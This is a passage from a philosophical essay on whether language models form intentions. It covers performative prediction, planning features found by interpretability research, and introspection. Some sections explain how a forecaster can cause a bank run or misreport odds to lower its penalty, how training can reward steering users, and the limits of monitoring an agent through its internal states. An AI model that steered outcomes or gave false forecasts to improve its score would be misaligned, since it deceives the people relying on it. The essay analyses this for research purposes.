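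Bratman denies that people must believe they will succeed in what they intend. A forgetful cyclist may intend to stop at a bookshop while thinking it quite likely that he will ride past, and a man may intend to move a fallen tree without believing that he can. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) quotes a condition from Setiya that leaves room for such cases. Under this condition, someone who does a thing intentionally must believe that he is doing it, or be more confident of it than he would otherwise be, or be doing it by doing other things that meet the condition. The man who doubts that he is moving the tree can still meet the condition, because he is moving it by pushing and knows that he is pushing.

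### Paul's objection

The philosopher Sarah Paul argues that intentions are distinctively practical attitudes, and that believing one will do something is not part of intending to do it. Paul accepts that people usually know what they are doing without watching themselves, but thinks they infer it from their intentions. Marta knows that she has decided to write to the shop and that she generally does what she decides, so she concludes that she will write. Her intention is her evidence for this prediction, so the two can't be the same thing.

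Belief theorists also have a problem about evidence. Before Marta decides, she has little evidence that she will write rather than phone, and believing something without evidence because you want it to be true is usually wishful thinking. Belief theorists can reply that this belief is harmless because it will make itself true. But the belief that she will phone would also make itself true, so she can't choose between the two beliefs on that basis. She needs a reason to prefer writing, perhaps that a letter leaves a record.

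White similarly argues in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* that an intention should result from deliberation, not be a consideration in it. Someone with a free afternoon could visit a friend or see a Van Gogh exhibition. Learning that he will probably choose the exhibition gives him no reason to choose it. White does not dispute that our intentions give us grounds to expect certain things of ourselves, but denies that these expectations can show whether we have good enough reasons for what we intend.

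Clark takes a position in between in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*. He argues that intending always brings the belief with it, but that the belief is not part of the intention. We don't have to choose between these views to judge a language model. Marušić and Schwenkler require the belief to come from practical reasoning, and Paul requires a practical attitude, so a self-fulfilling forecast is not enough for an intention on either view.

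A language model's predictions fulfil themselves during generation. If the program draws tokens at exactly the probabilities the network outputs, "refund" will appear 60% of the time when the network gives it 0.6, and 90% of the time when the network gives it 0.9. Since any probabilities would be accurate in this way, their accuracy doesn't explain why the network produced these and not others.

### A forecast that can break a bank

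In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. In a simpler version of their example, the AI announces a probability p that the bank will fail. If p is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the true probability of failure, q, is 10%. If p is 50% or more, depositors rush to withdraw their money and q is 98%.

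The average penalty is the one used in pretraining:

L(p, q) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Two announcements are accurate once the AI has made them, and their penalties are

announce 10%: −0.1 log 0.1 − 0.9 log 0.9 ≈ 0.325

announce 98%: −0.98 log 0.98 − 0.02 log 0.02 ≈ 0.098

The second penalty is lower because a nearly certain event is easier to forecast.

Suppose developers install many copies of the AI, each in a different town with its own bank, and keep the copies with the lowest penalties. The remaining copies will announce 98%, in towns where the bank has almost certainly failed. This happens even if nobody wants it, because the developers are selecting forecasts by L(p, q) with q changing along with p. A forecast that makes its outcome easier to predict therefore gets a lower penalty.

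Now suppose that the AI takes the outcome as given and adjusts its forecast towards the failure rate it observes. Its final forecast then depends only on where it starts. If it starts at 30%, about one bank in ten fails, so it moves down to 10% and stays there. If it starts at 60%, nearly every bank fails, so it moves up to 98% and stays there. An AI that has settled at 10% has no reason to switch to 98%, because with q held at 10%, announcing 98% would carry a penalty of about 3.52. This calculation leaves out the run that the announcement would cause.

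An AI of either kind can end up announcing 98% and causing a run. We can tell the two kinds apart by changing the consequences. Suppose a new law makes banks safer, so that the probability of failure is 1% if depositors stay calm and 70% if they run. The accurate announcements are now 1%, with a penalty of 0.056, and 70%, with a penalty of 0.611. If the developers keep selecting for low penalties, they will get copies that announce 1%, and the runs will stop. The AI that takes outcomes as given will lower its forecast from 98% to 70%, which is still high enough to cause a run.

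Whether a prediction that causes its own outcome counts as an action depends on whether it is selected because of what it causes. The AI that takes outcomes as given is like the detective whose list reaches the grocer. Its output affects what happens, but it doesn't choose that output for its effects.

This criterion is weaker than intention. Natural selection favours a moth's camouflage for its effect on birds, but the moth didn't plan that effect. In the towns, the developers' procedure does the selecting, and a single copy may contain only the number 98%. The arguments about dangerous agents depend heavily on whether selection happens only in training or also inside the system while it runs. A copy that had only acquired a habit would keep announcing 98% until the developers selected again. A copy that computed the effects of its announcements could change its forecast on the day the law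 changed, and might find other ways to make banks predictable.

### When steering and accuracy come apart

Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for predictions that influence what they predict. Some are self-fulfilling, like the bank forecast, and others are self-defeating. If a traffic service forecasts a jam on the main road, drivers may take another route and the jam may never form.

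The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that this problem invalidated economic forecasts in general. As *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts, three later scholars replied that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast, called a fixed point, will be accurate after it is announced. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) points out that an accurate forecast may still be a bad one to make. We forecast illness partly to prevent it, so a hospital would not want a forecast that came true because nobody acted on it.

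Most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts do not affect outcomes. Without that assumption, the best-scoring forecast may be inaccurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, when the influence is smooth and varies in a fairly general way, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is accurate once announced. For example, suppose the bank's true probability of failure is 0.35 + 0.5p, where p is the announced probability. The only accurate announcement is 70%, with a penalty of 0.611. Announcing 90% raises the true probability to only 80%, but the penalty falls to 0.545. A forecaster that knew its own influence and cared only about its score would announce 90% for its effect on the outcome, without believing it. So a system can steer events by its predictions without holding the kind of self-fulfilling belief that Velleman describes.

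The problem gets worse when someone uses the forecasts to make a decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) discusses an example by Othman and Sandholm, and the same numbers can be applied to Marta's refund. Suppose a scaffold has drafted two emails, one with a 50% chance of getting the refund and the other with a 25% chance. The scaffold sends whichever email the predictor rates more likely to succeed, and training penalises the predictor only for its forecast about that email.

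If the predictor is honest, the scaffold sends the first email and the average penalty is 0.693. If the predictor gives the first email only a 20% chance, the scaffold sends the second, which the predictor correctly forecasts at 25%, and the average penalty falls to 0.562. Nobody tests the false forecast because the first email is never sent, and Marta's chance of getting her money has halved. (The rules for training the Scientist AI exclude this kind of scoring.) Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and score each one by how much it outperforms the others. An outcome that is easy to predict then helps them all equally, so no predictor gains by steering towards it.

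### Whether training creates such selection

The developers in the bank example compared whole systems by their scores, but training usually uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the penalty. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the result depends on what the gradient calculation includes. Ordinary training on forecasts computes how a different forecast would have scored against the outcome that occurred, but not how it would have changed that outcome. It therefore leads towards fixed points without favouring any one of them. Policy gradients, a common method in reinforcement learning, make an output more likely if a high reward followed it, so the output gets credit for everything it caused, including an outcome that was easier to predict.

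Pretraining is of the first kind, since its text is already fixed. Rewarding a model for good forecasts doesn't have to encourage it to steer events either. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes training on already resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. The model could learn from the accuracy of its forecasts but couldn't affect the events, because they were already over.

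Training can select outputs for their effects even when the official objective hasn't changed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this with a very small learner in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In each round, the learner guessed two numbers that varied randomly around zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero in the next round, and so easy to guess. Ordinary gradient training did not exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners then often guessed above 0.5, which was a worse guess in that round but made the next round easier.

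The learner consisted of two adjustable numbers, so it couldn't have had a plan. The selection came from the procedure that copied the successful learners. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the score, and *revealed* if the learner would come to behave that way with enough capacity and training. In the bank example, the incentive to cause a run is present in both kinds of training but revealed in only one.

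In a simulated news service, adding population-based training also made recommenders change their users' interests earlier, faster and more. Moving learners between environments, so that they did not benefit from changes they had made earlier, solved the problem in the small test but not in the news service.

Hudson trained predictors in a toy world with eight possible actions and let the gradient include each prediction's effect on the decision-maker's choice. The predictors became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took but less accurate across all actions, because they had learned to steer the choice. When Hudson removed that part of the gradient, which resembles training on historical data, the steering decreased. It decreased faster and further when two different predictions from the same model competed. These experiments show what happens if training rewards steering,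 but not how often ordinary training rewards it.

A model might begin to steer outcomes even if its training never rewarded doing so. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out that historical data contains no cases in which the model's own forecast affected the outcome. Training on such data therefore gives the model no incentive either to account for its influence or to ignore it. Suppose people train a model on old share prices and then trade on its forecasts. A forecast of a fall could lead people to sell, causing the fall. A model that searched for the best-scoring forecast would tend to favour highly predictable worlds, and Hubinger and colleagues note that live humans are harder to predict than dead ones.

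They would prefer a predictor that ignored the effects of its own predictions, a property they call consequence-blindness, but they doubt anyone can reliably train for it. One alternative is to ask the model about a world in which nobody reads its answer. That might also fail if other AIs in that world could predict what the answer would have been.

A text generator could make its predictions easier without affecting the outside world, by writing text that is easy to continue. If a model continuing the story about Marta writes "The end" straight after she opens her laptop, there is nothing difficult left to predict. A model selected for low penalties on its own generated text would favour such endings, or repeat one word for ever. Pretraining doesn't select for this, because its text is fixed. The low entropy that Asvin G. and Lindsey found in post-trained models first appeared after training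 on fixed examples, which doesn't reward a model for making its own future text predictable, so it isn't clear evidence of such steering.

### Is all action self-fulfilling prediction?

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, goes further than the belief theory of intention. It holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error, either by changing the prediction, which is perception, or by changing the world, which is action. When someone raises an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and the muscles move until the sensations match the prediction.

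In this theory, "prediction" covers what an agent wants as well as what it expects, which is why every action can seem to be a self-fulfilling prediction. A hungry animal with no food nearby has good evidence that it will stay hungry, but in the theory's sense it predicts being fed. If it only wanted to avoid surprises, it could stay in a dark room. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) explains that the theory represents both preferences and beliefs as probability distributions. The agent assumes that it has achieved its goals and infers what it most probably did to achieve them. Its wants and expectations remain distinct, although they have the same mathematical form.

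A base model can make the same kind of inference. If the prompt says that Marta got her refund and then introduces the email that persuaded the shop, the model will write an email that probably fits that outcome. But the goal came from whoever wrote the prompt, and the model would just as readily write the email that made the shop refuse if the prompt called for it.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) apply active inference to language models in *Predictive Minds*. They regard the models' outputs as actions because people publish the text, carry out plans it contains and feed it to other software. In their view, the models mostly lack quick feedback on these effects. People see the results of their movements at once, but the effects of a model's text could reach a model only when developers trained a new one, every year or so. They expect developers to close this gap by training on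 text that earlier models produced, on conversations with users or, eventually, on a continuous stream of responses. Models would then learn to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents.

The bank example gives a reason to doubt that last step. An AI that keeps adjusting its forecasts to bank failures it helped cause is in a closed loop, but it still has no preference between calm and a run. Similarly, retraining a language model on the consequences of its own text could make it better at predicting a world it has influenced without giving it any tendency to choose that world. Such a tendency arises only if something compares outputs by their consequences, as policy gradients do, or as developers do when they keep whichever version scores best after release.

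## Looking for intentions inside the model

When Marta decides to write to the shop, the decision ends her hesitation between writing and phoning, leads her to look for the receipt, and lasts until she has posted the letter. Nobody can point to that decision in her brain. In a language model, however, researchers can read every number as the network runs and change one to see what difference it makes. They can therefore look for a state that plays the same role in the model as Marta's decision plays in her. A system need not have such a state, even if training has shaped it for the effects of its outputs. For example, the copy of the bank forecaster that had only acquired a habit of announcing 98% had no such state.

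### What an intention does

This search usually starts from Bratman's planning theory, according to which people need intentions as well as beliefs and desires because they have little time to think and have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Intentions help by letting them settle a question once and build on the answer. A plan can also be partial, as when Marta decides in the morning to write and leaves the wording until the evening.

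*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises what Bratman thinks an intention does once someone has it. If Marta intends to write a letter this evening, she has to work out how to do it, she rules out conflicting intentions such as spending the whole evening at the cinema, and she keeps track of whether her attempts are succeeding. Desires work differently, since Marta can want to see a film and write the letter on the same evening without any confusion, but she can't sensibly intend both.

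The philosopher Iwan Williams applies this theory to language models in a preprint, *Intention-like representations in language models?*, which he explains in an interview, the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*. He uses five marks of intention, drawn largely from Bratman:

1. Directive function. An intention, like the shopper's list, is there to bring about what it represents, and not to record what is already so.
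2. A range of distances in time. People can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
3. A range of abstraction. A dancer may intend an exact sequence of movements, whereas someone who intends to get a well-paid job has left open which job, when and how.
4. Commitment. An intention settles which of several competing options to pursue, fits with the person's other intentions, and stays in place unless there is a reason to reconsider.
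5. A role in planning. Intending an end leads people to look for means to it and to rule out whatever would get in the way.

Williams does not offer these marks as a definition. A state could have some of them and lack others, or have one only to a limited degree. An animal, for example, might be able to intend things only for the next five minutes. He therefore doubts that "Do language models have intentions?" has a simple yes-or-no answer. The marks also depend on one another, since an abstract intention needs to be filled in by planning, and planning can't start until something is settled.

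### A vector for "opposite of"

Williams's first candidate comes from work by Todd and colleagues. If a prompt reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a language model will probably continue with "down". The prompt never mentions opposites, so the network has to infer the task from the examples. Todd and colleagues looked for the part of the network's activity that encodes the task.

They concentrated on attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran the network on many prompts for one task and recorded each head's average output at the end of the prompt. Then they scrambled the examples, which made the network much worse at the task, and put back one head's average output at a time to see how far this restored the right answer. Adding up the average outputs of the heads that helped most gives what they call a function vector:

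v(task) = Σ āₕ(task)

Here āₕ is the average output of head h, and the sum runs over the selected heads. Friedman and Duede explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that averaging keeps what a task's examples have in common and drops what is specific to each.

In the important test, the researchers moved the "opposite of" vector to a new context. They gave the network a single word, such as "common", with no examples, and added the vector to its activity. The network produced "rare". Other vectors made it translate English words into Spanish or name the capitals of countries.

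A function vector represents a task and causes the network to perform it, which is roughly what we expect of an intention. It is also abstract, because "opposite of" leads from "up" to "down" and from "common" to "rare". But the study provides no evidence that the network chose this task over another, or that it would look for a different way to the answer if the usual one were blocked. People playing word-association games also fall into a pattern after a few examples, perhaps without deciding to.

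### A rhyme chosen in advance

Williams's second candidate looks more like planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have improvised the line word by word and chosen a rhyme only at the end, or it might have picked "rabbit" first and written a line that led there. The couplet is the same either way, so the researchers had to look inside the model to find out which it had done.

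A network's own units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained simpler components to replace parts of the network. Given the same inputs, these components produce nearly the same outputs, but far fewer of their units are active at once, and many of the units correspond to something a person can name. The researchers call these units features. An output feature makes the network more likely to produce a particular word or kind of word.

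An output feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Features for the sound of the rhyme seemed to have activated both this feature and features for other words that fit, such as "habit". A simplified stand-in may not work the way the original network does, so the researchers also changed activity in the original. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the end of the first line, the model wrote a different second line that ended in "habit". When they put in "green", the second line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The earlier words in that line also changed, so the line still made sense.

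Maar, Paperno and colleagues have since looked for the same thing in other models, using a much simpler method, in *What's the Plan?* (2026). They added a vector to the network's activity at the end of the first line, which changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They found this in many models, along with similar effects in question answering, where the network prepares for an answer it hasn't reached yet.

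*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets a stricter standard. To count as a plan, an internal state must cause a particular later word *and* shape the words before it so that the later word fits. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. In the Qwen-3 family, which ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models were better at this, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had the beginnings of the mechanism. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

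Together, these studies make it unlikely that such models write verse purely by improvising. A network that only ever predicts one token at a time can have a state at the start of a line that represents the line's end and shapes the words in between, which removes one popular argument against planning. However, the plans are short. Friedman and Duede report that both of Williams's candidates can concern content at least ten tokens ahead, which is about a line of verse. The models in these studies are well behind the best current ones, so this short range may not be a good guide to newer networks.

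### Causing an output and having the job of causing it

Williams calls the result mixed in the preprint's abstract, which appears on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page. He finds fairly good evidence for distance, abstraction and planning, although the ranges are narrower than in people. He is less sure about directive function, because that depends on what a function is.

Some philosophers hold that a part's function is whatever it contributes to what the whole system does. By this standard both candidates are directive, since adding the vector or suppressing the feature changes the output in the expected way. Other philosophers hold that a part's function depends on its history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive and so explains why animals have hearts today. On this view, a state inside a network is directive only if training favoured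 it *because* it brought about certain outputs.

This requirement is hard to satisfy because the network generates no text during pretraining. If a state for "opposite of" helped the network at that stage, it helped by improving predictions of what somebody had written. On the historical account, the state's function would then be to represent what kind of list this is, as a belief does. Later making a chatbot write "rare" would be a side effect of that state, like the sound a heart makes as it pumps blood.

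Post-training can change this. When developers reward a model's own replies, they favour internal states because of the replies those states produce. Williams therefore suggests that some language models may have states with a directive function in the historical sense, while others have states that merely cause outputs. This distinction does not exactly match the one between base models and post-trained models, because some post-training also uses existing text, in the form of examples of good replies. Only feedback on what the model itself wrote selects a state for its effects. A state can also acquire a new function without changing much, as feathers that first kept animals warm later helped some of them fly.

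When a user submits a long prompt, the network processes all of it before producing a token, so a function vector that is active halfway through the prompt isn't causing any output yet. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Williams concludes that the same vector may be descriptive while the network processes the prompt and directive once it starts producing output.

The causal account seems to be the one that matters for the arguments about dangerous agents. Suppose a disk error produced a file of weights identical to a trained model's. On the historical account, none of the states of a model running on those weights would have a function, but it would send the same emails and resist shutdown no more or less than the trained model. The history is still useful as evidence, because a state that training favoured for getting refunds is more likely to keep steering the model towards refunds in a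 new situation than one that only helped to predict text about them.

### "Rabbit" or "habit"

Williams finds the weakest resemblance to intention in the model's lack of commitment. Before the second line of the couplet begins, the features for "rabbit", "habit" and other rhymes are active together, and all of them seem to influence the words that follow. Because the program samples each token at random, Williams says, the model might end seven lines in ten with "rabbit" and the rest with something else. A person who intends to holiday in Denmark has given up on going to Thailand for those two weeks, whereas each rhyme feature in the network only makes its own word more likely.

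Changing the sampling step wouldn't fix this. If the program always picked the most probable token, the model would write the same couplet every time, but the rival features would still be active side by side, so the network wouldn't have settled on one. Williams suspects that the problem is fundamental to the architecture, since a network that can do its task well by giving weight to several answers at once doesn't need to choose between them. He leaves open the possibility that researchers will find another state that settles the choice.

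Perhaps, though, we should look for commitment in the text. Once the program has drawn a token, the token stays in the input and constrains everything after it. Suppose that, before the second line, a model would end it with "rabbit" 60% of the time and "habit" 40%. The words "His hunger was" suit both endings equally, so the chances don't change. Then the program draws "like a starving", which is, let us say, ten times as likely on the way to "rabbit" as on the way to "habit". The chance of "rabbit" becomes

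(0.6 × 10) / (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.94

and the question is all but settled.

The problem is that someone who has decided on "rabbit" chooses "starving" to reach that ending, whereas in this example the program draws "starving" while the ending is still open, and the draw settles it. By the time the model is committed, only one word is left to write, so the commitment has almost nothing to guide. The commitment would also be easy to undo. If somebody changed "like a starving" to "a powerful", we would expect the model to continue towards "habit", whereas a poet set on "rabbit" would try to repair the line. The experiments with planted words by Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that post-trained models register such interruptions, but a model could register one without returning to the original plan.

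The reply is more convincing when a model writes down its plan. If it reasons in text before answering and the text includes "end on *rabbit*", sampling those words settles how the line will end before the line begins, and the later words can follow from that decision. Coding agents do something like this when they list steps and then carry them out. In such cases the commitment, if there is one, belongs to the network together with its notes, so examining a single feature would not reveal it.

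Friedman and Duede dispute the standard instead. They point out that people often carry out one plan in a way that keeps a second available. A traveller might book a slightly worse train because a later one runs on the same line. The influence of "habit" on a line that ends in "rabbit" could be similar. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because people normally use a fallback only when the first plan fails, and the model can sample "habit" when nothing has gone wrong with "rabbit". Researchers could test whether "habit" works as a fallback by blocking "rabbit" halfway through the line and checking whether the influence of "habit" grows only then.

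It may also be a mistake to look for commitment at the level of single words. "Rabbit" and "habit" are two ways to achieve the same end, a rhyme with "grab it". Marta can be firmly committed to getting her money back while still undecided between writing and phoning. The experiment with "green" is evidence against the network having this kind of commitment to rhyming, since the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green" and gave up the rhyme. A stronger commitment would have restored the rhyme. But the researchers changed the network's activity directly, which has no ordinary equivalent in human life, and a large enough change might override any commitment.

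This matters for judging how dangerous an agent is. An agent that wavers between two ways of breaking into the shop's payment system is no safer than one that has chosen a method. It would be less dangerous if it were so weakly committed to the goal that a small obstacle or a word from Marta made it stop.

### Verdicts from ordinary talk and behaviour

Many philosophers approach the question without examining particular vectors. Cappelen and Dever start from ordinary descriptions of ChatGPT, such as that it answers questions and makes suggestions, and hold that a system that can do these things has beliefs and desires. They also adopt a broad account of desire, on which a system desires something if it has enough features from a list. The list includes tending to do what it believes will bring the thing about, having its attention drawn by relevant information, taking pleasure in the prospect,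 and wanting what it needs to survive. A chat assistant plausibly has the first two features but not the last two, so whether it has desires on this account depends largely on how many features are enough.

The advantage of this method is that it doesn't require more proof from machines than we require from people. Without checking a colleague's brain for the right circuit, we say that they answered a question. But we also say that a satnav suggests a route, and few people conclude that it wants us to arrive. A sceptic can accept the ordinary description and deny that it is literally true, so the argument needs an independent reason to take the description literally.

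In *What are Large Language Models Doing?*, Frankish (2023) writes that treating language models as having beliefs and desires helps us considerably to predict their replies. He finds it implausible either to say that they have communicative desires and perform speech acts, such as asserting or promising, or to deny it.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words need certain kinds of intention behind them to have a literal meaning, that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions, and that the models' outputs therefore have no literal meaning. The shop's owner understood the refund request, which may be a reason to reject one of the premises. Mandelkern and Linzen, for instance, have suggested that a model's words can have meaning because the model belongs to our linguistic community, whatever happens inside it.

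On a traditional account, someone who asserts something must intend the hearer to believe it. The rhyming study doesn't provide evidence of such an intention, because it shows only a state that leads to the word "rabbit", not one that leads to anyone thinking of a rabbit. Similarly, finding that a model plans to write "please refund" would not show that it plans to get a refund. Williams and Tim Bayne propose a middle category, proto-assertion, modelled on how children come to assert things. In another paper listed by PhilPeople, Williams and several co-authors distinguish three kinds of intention that an artist might need, and argue that all three may arise in at least some generative models.

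In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein separate two questions that the other positions tend to treat as one. They think language models have internal states that represent the world, but they are less sure that the models have stable dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires. According to interpretationism, to desire something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If a model's behaviour changes whenever someone rewords the prompt, it is hard to say what outcome the behaviour is meant to bring about. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

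They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent. An assistant playing chess today has no interest in the poems it wrote yesterday, but it does try to win. Or perhaps a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the changing outputs, and some of what the model writes doesn't reflect what it believes. The second reply is too easy to give unless the hidden goal predicts *which* rewordings will change the behaviour. The first is more promising for judging a single email, but it leaves less behaviour to go on, because an agent that exists for one conversation has to show within that conversation that it will take different routes to the same goal.

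Games provide some evidence. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues found that a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 offered more as proposer if it had already played the responder. The GPT-4 version didn't change its offers, but as responder it asked for less if it had already been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think such adjustments suggest planning. The adjustments could also occur because the earlier round is still in the input and makes a generous continuation more likely.

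Coding agents are stronger evidence of intentions, because they divide a task into parts, test their work and try again when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein still see three difficulties: the goal comes from the user's prompt, the agent starts each session without memories, and training produces shallow habits rather than a coherent set of aims. The first doesn't seem serious, because a builder whose goals come from a client still intends to put up the wall. The second applies only to some products, since other scaffolds keep notes between sessions. The third is the important one, and neither checking a list of marks of intention nor looking at one successful task can settle it.

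### Why a look inside is not enough

Friedman and Duede think that matching internal states to a list of marks is too fragile, because different mental states can pass the same test. For example, a lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent without believing it, but would say many of the same things in court either way. We tell acceptance from belief by observing the lawyer outside court or when the stakes are higher. A classifier trained on internal activity would need data from similarly varied situations to make that distinction, or to tell an intention from a passing inclination.

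Friedman and Duede compare the problem to one in neuroscience. Nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. Researchers misread how electric fish process electrical signals until they watched the fish catch prey, which showed that broad signals were mostly communication and narrow ones came from food. Friedman and Duede likewise want researchers to vary a model's training, prompts, tools and memory, and to see what it does before naming its parts.

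Behaviour alone, in turn, may not reveal the process that produced it. The couplet about the rabbit could have been planned or improvised, and only an intervention inside the network could show which. Some work now combines behavioural and internal evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies an agent that has to reach a goal square on a grid. It compares the agent's moves with the best possible ones across different layouts and analyses the network's internal representations.

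An experiment by Kwon in *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) shows how much a model's internal activity can differ from its outward behavior. It concerns the user's intentions rather than the model's. In the test messages, a user shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and either says they are proud of it or asks for blunt criticism. Both versions end with exactly the same words, so any difference in the network's activity at that point has to come from what it computed earlier.

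A simple classifier could tell from that activity whether the person wanted praise or criticism. It was right every time in all six models tested, even with phrasings absent from its training data, whereas a classifier given only the words did no better than chance. The information was also present in the two base models that Kwon tested. Yet three of the six models often failed to use it. When someone only wanted their work recognised, these three avoided offering feedback in just 57% to 65% of replies, while the other three did so in 82% to 93%.

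Kwon then tried to make the 3-billion-weight Qwen model act on what it represented. Pushing the model's activity along the average difference between "wants praise" and "wants criticism" didn't work at the layer where the classifier did best. Pushing along a related direction six layers later raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 98%, and none of 48 random directions of the same strength had as large an effect. A plain instruction gave 93%, while a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the share to 45%.

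So a network can represent what somebody wants several layers before that information affects the output, and sometimes it never does. Similarly, Anscombe's detective may know that the shopper wants butter and do nothing about it. Kwon notes that classifiers often succeed at earlier layers than interventions do, even for information a model normally uses. Kwon also reports that the push made the two smaller Qwen models withhold criticism from people who had asked for it. The share of replies containing feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one model and from 80% to 12% in the other. In a second test, about whether someone wanted sympathy or solutions, random pushes worked about as well as the chosen one.

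The gap matters for anyone who hopes to monitor AI agents by reading their internal states. Suppose a monitor finds a representation of "get into the shop's payment system" in Marta's assistant. It might be the assistant's plan, its interpretation of a suspicious email, or an option it has represented but will never use. To tell which, the monitor would have to suppress the representation and see whether the assistant's next tool call changed, then block the tool call and see whether the assistant tried another way in.

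## Does the system know what it is doing without observing it?

Instead of searching the network for a plan, Marta could ask her assistant what it is doing. This works well with people. If Marta's brother asks what she is doing at her desk, she can tell him, without looking at her hands or the page, that she is writing to the shop. Someone watching through the window would have to work it out from what he saw. Anscombe thought that knowledge like Marta's is part of what makes an action intentional, so we can ask whether an AI system knows what it is doing as Marta does or only as the onlooker does.

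### Knowledge that comes from deciding

Anscombe imagines someone who directs the construction of a building he cannot see, only by giving orders and without receiving reports. If the builders carry out his orders, he knows what is being built because he decided it, whereas an inspector on the site knows because she looked. In terms Anscombe borrows from Thomas Aquinas, the inspector's knowledge is "derived from the objects known", while the director's practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands".

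"Cause" has an unusual sense here. Schwenkler, in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, explains it with the example of Vashti, who is cracking an egg to make a soufflé. Somebody else could make the same movements while starting an omelette. Vashti's understanding of what she is doing makes her movements a step towards a soufflé. In Aristotle's terms, her knowledge is the formal cause of the action, which makes it the kind of thing it is, rather than an earlier event that sets her hand moving.

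An agent could know what it is doing without that knowledge affecting what it does. Wittgenstein imagined leaves that think "Now I'll go this way" as the wind blows them about. The leaves are right every time, but they would go the same way without the thought. Schwenkler therefore adds that agents use practical knowledge to keep their actions in line with what they intend. If someone thinks "Now I press Button A" but presses Button B, the mistake is in the pressing, and she will correct that. An assistant that writes "I will now email the shop" before each tool call might be like the leaves if it would have made the same calls without writing this.

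Practical knowledge can also come before there is anything to observe. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, points out that signals from the muscles take some 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, whereas a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows it before she starts. This knowledge is fairly general. People know that they are raising an arm, but not which muscles are contracting. So the question for a model is whether it knows that it is asking for a refund, and it would be unfair to expect it to know which parts of its network are active.

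Predicting one's own behaviour accurately is different from knowing what one is doing without observation. Marta's brother may predict that she will write rather than phone because he knows her habits, and she could predict it in the same way. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and these models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Song and colleagues replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to them, and that each model is most similar to itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, concludes from this work that models have privileged access to what they have learned, but not that they are aware of their own processing. In either case, the prediction does not help produce the behaviour, and even philosophers who regard intentions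 as beliefs hold that the belief must bring about the action.

A language model can also find out what it is doing by reading its own output, as Marta could by rereading her letter. Lindsey does not count this as introspection, because an introspective report must depend on the internal state it describes without relying on text the model has already produced.

### Ten carbon copies

If Anscombe is right, it seems that nobody can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, states this as a general thesis and presents Davidson's best-known counterexample to it. A man writes heavily on a stack of carbon paper to make ten legible copies at once. He has no confidence that the marks are reaching the bottom sheet. If they are, he is intentionally making ten copies without knowing it.

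Michael Thompson replies that the ordinary copier checks the sheets afterwards and, if the last few are blank, starts again with those. He is making ten copies all along, even if it takes him five rounds, and he knows this from the first stroke. Schwenkler answers with Anscombe's man at the pump. Suppose someone tells him that the pipe often breaks and gives him a gauge that shows how much poison is reaching the tank. He may be filling the tank on purpose without knowing it, and he can find out only by looking at the gauge.

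In *Success and Knowledge in action*, Kneer tries to save Anscombe's account but thinks it faces an even stronger objection. While the man is still writing, it isn't settled whether he will succeed, so he cannot know that he will. Carter argues against the knowledge requirement with a new case that gives more weight to the agent's control over what happens.

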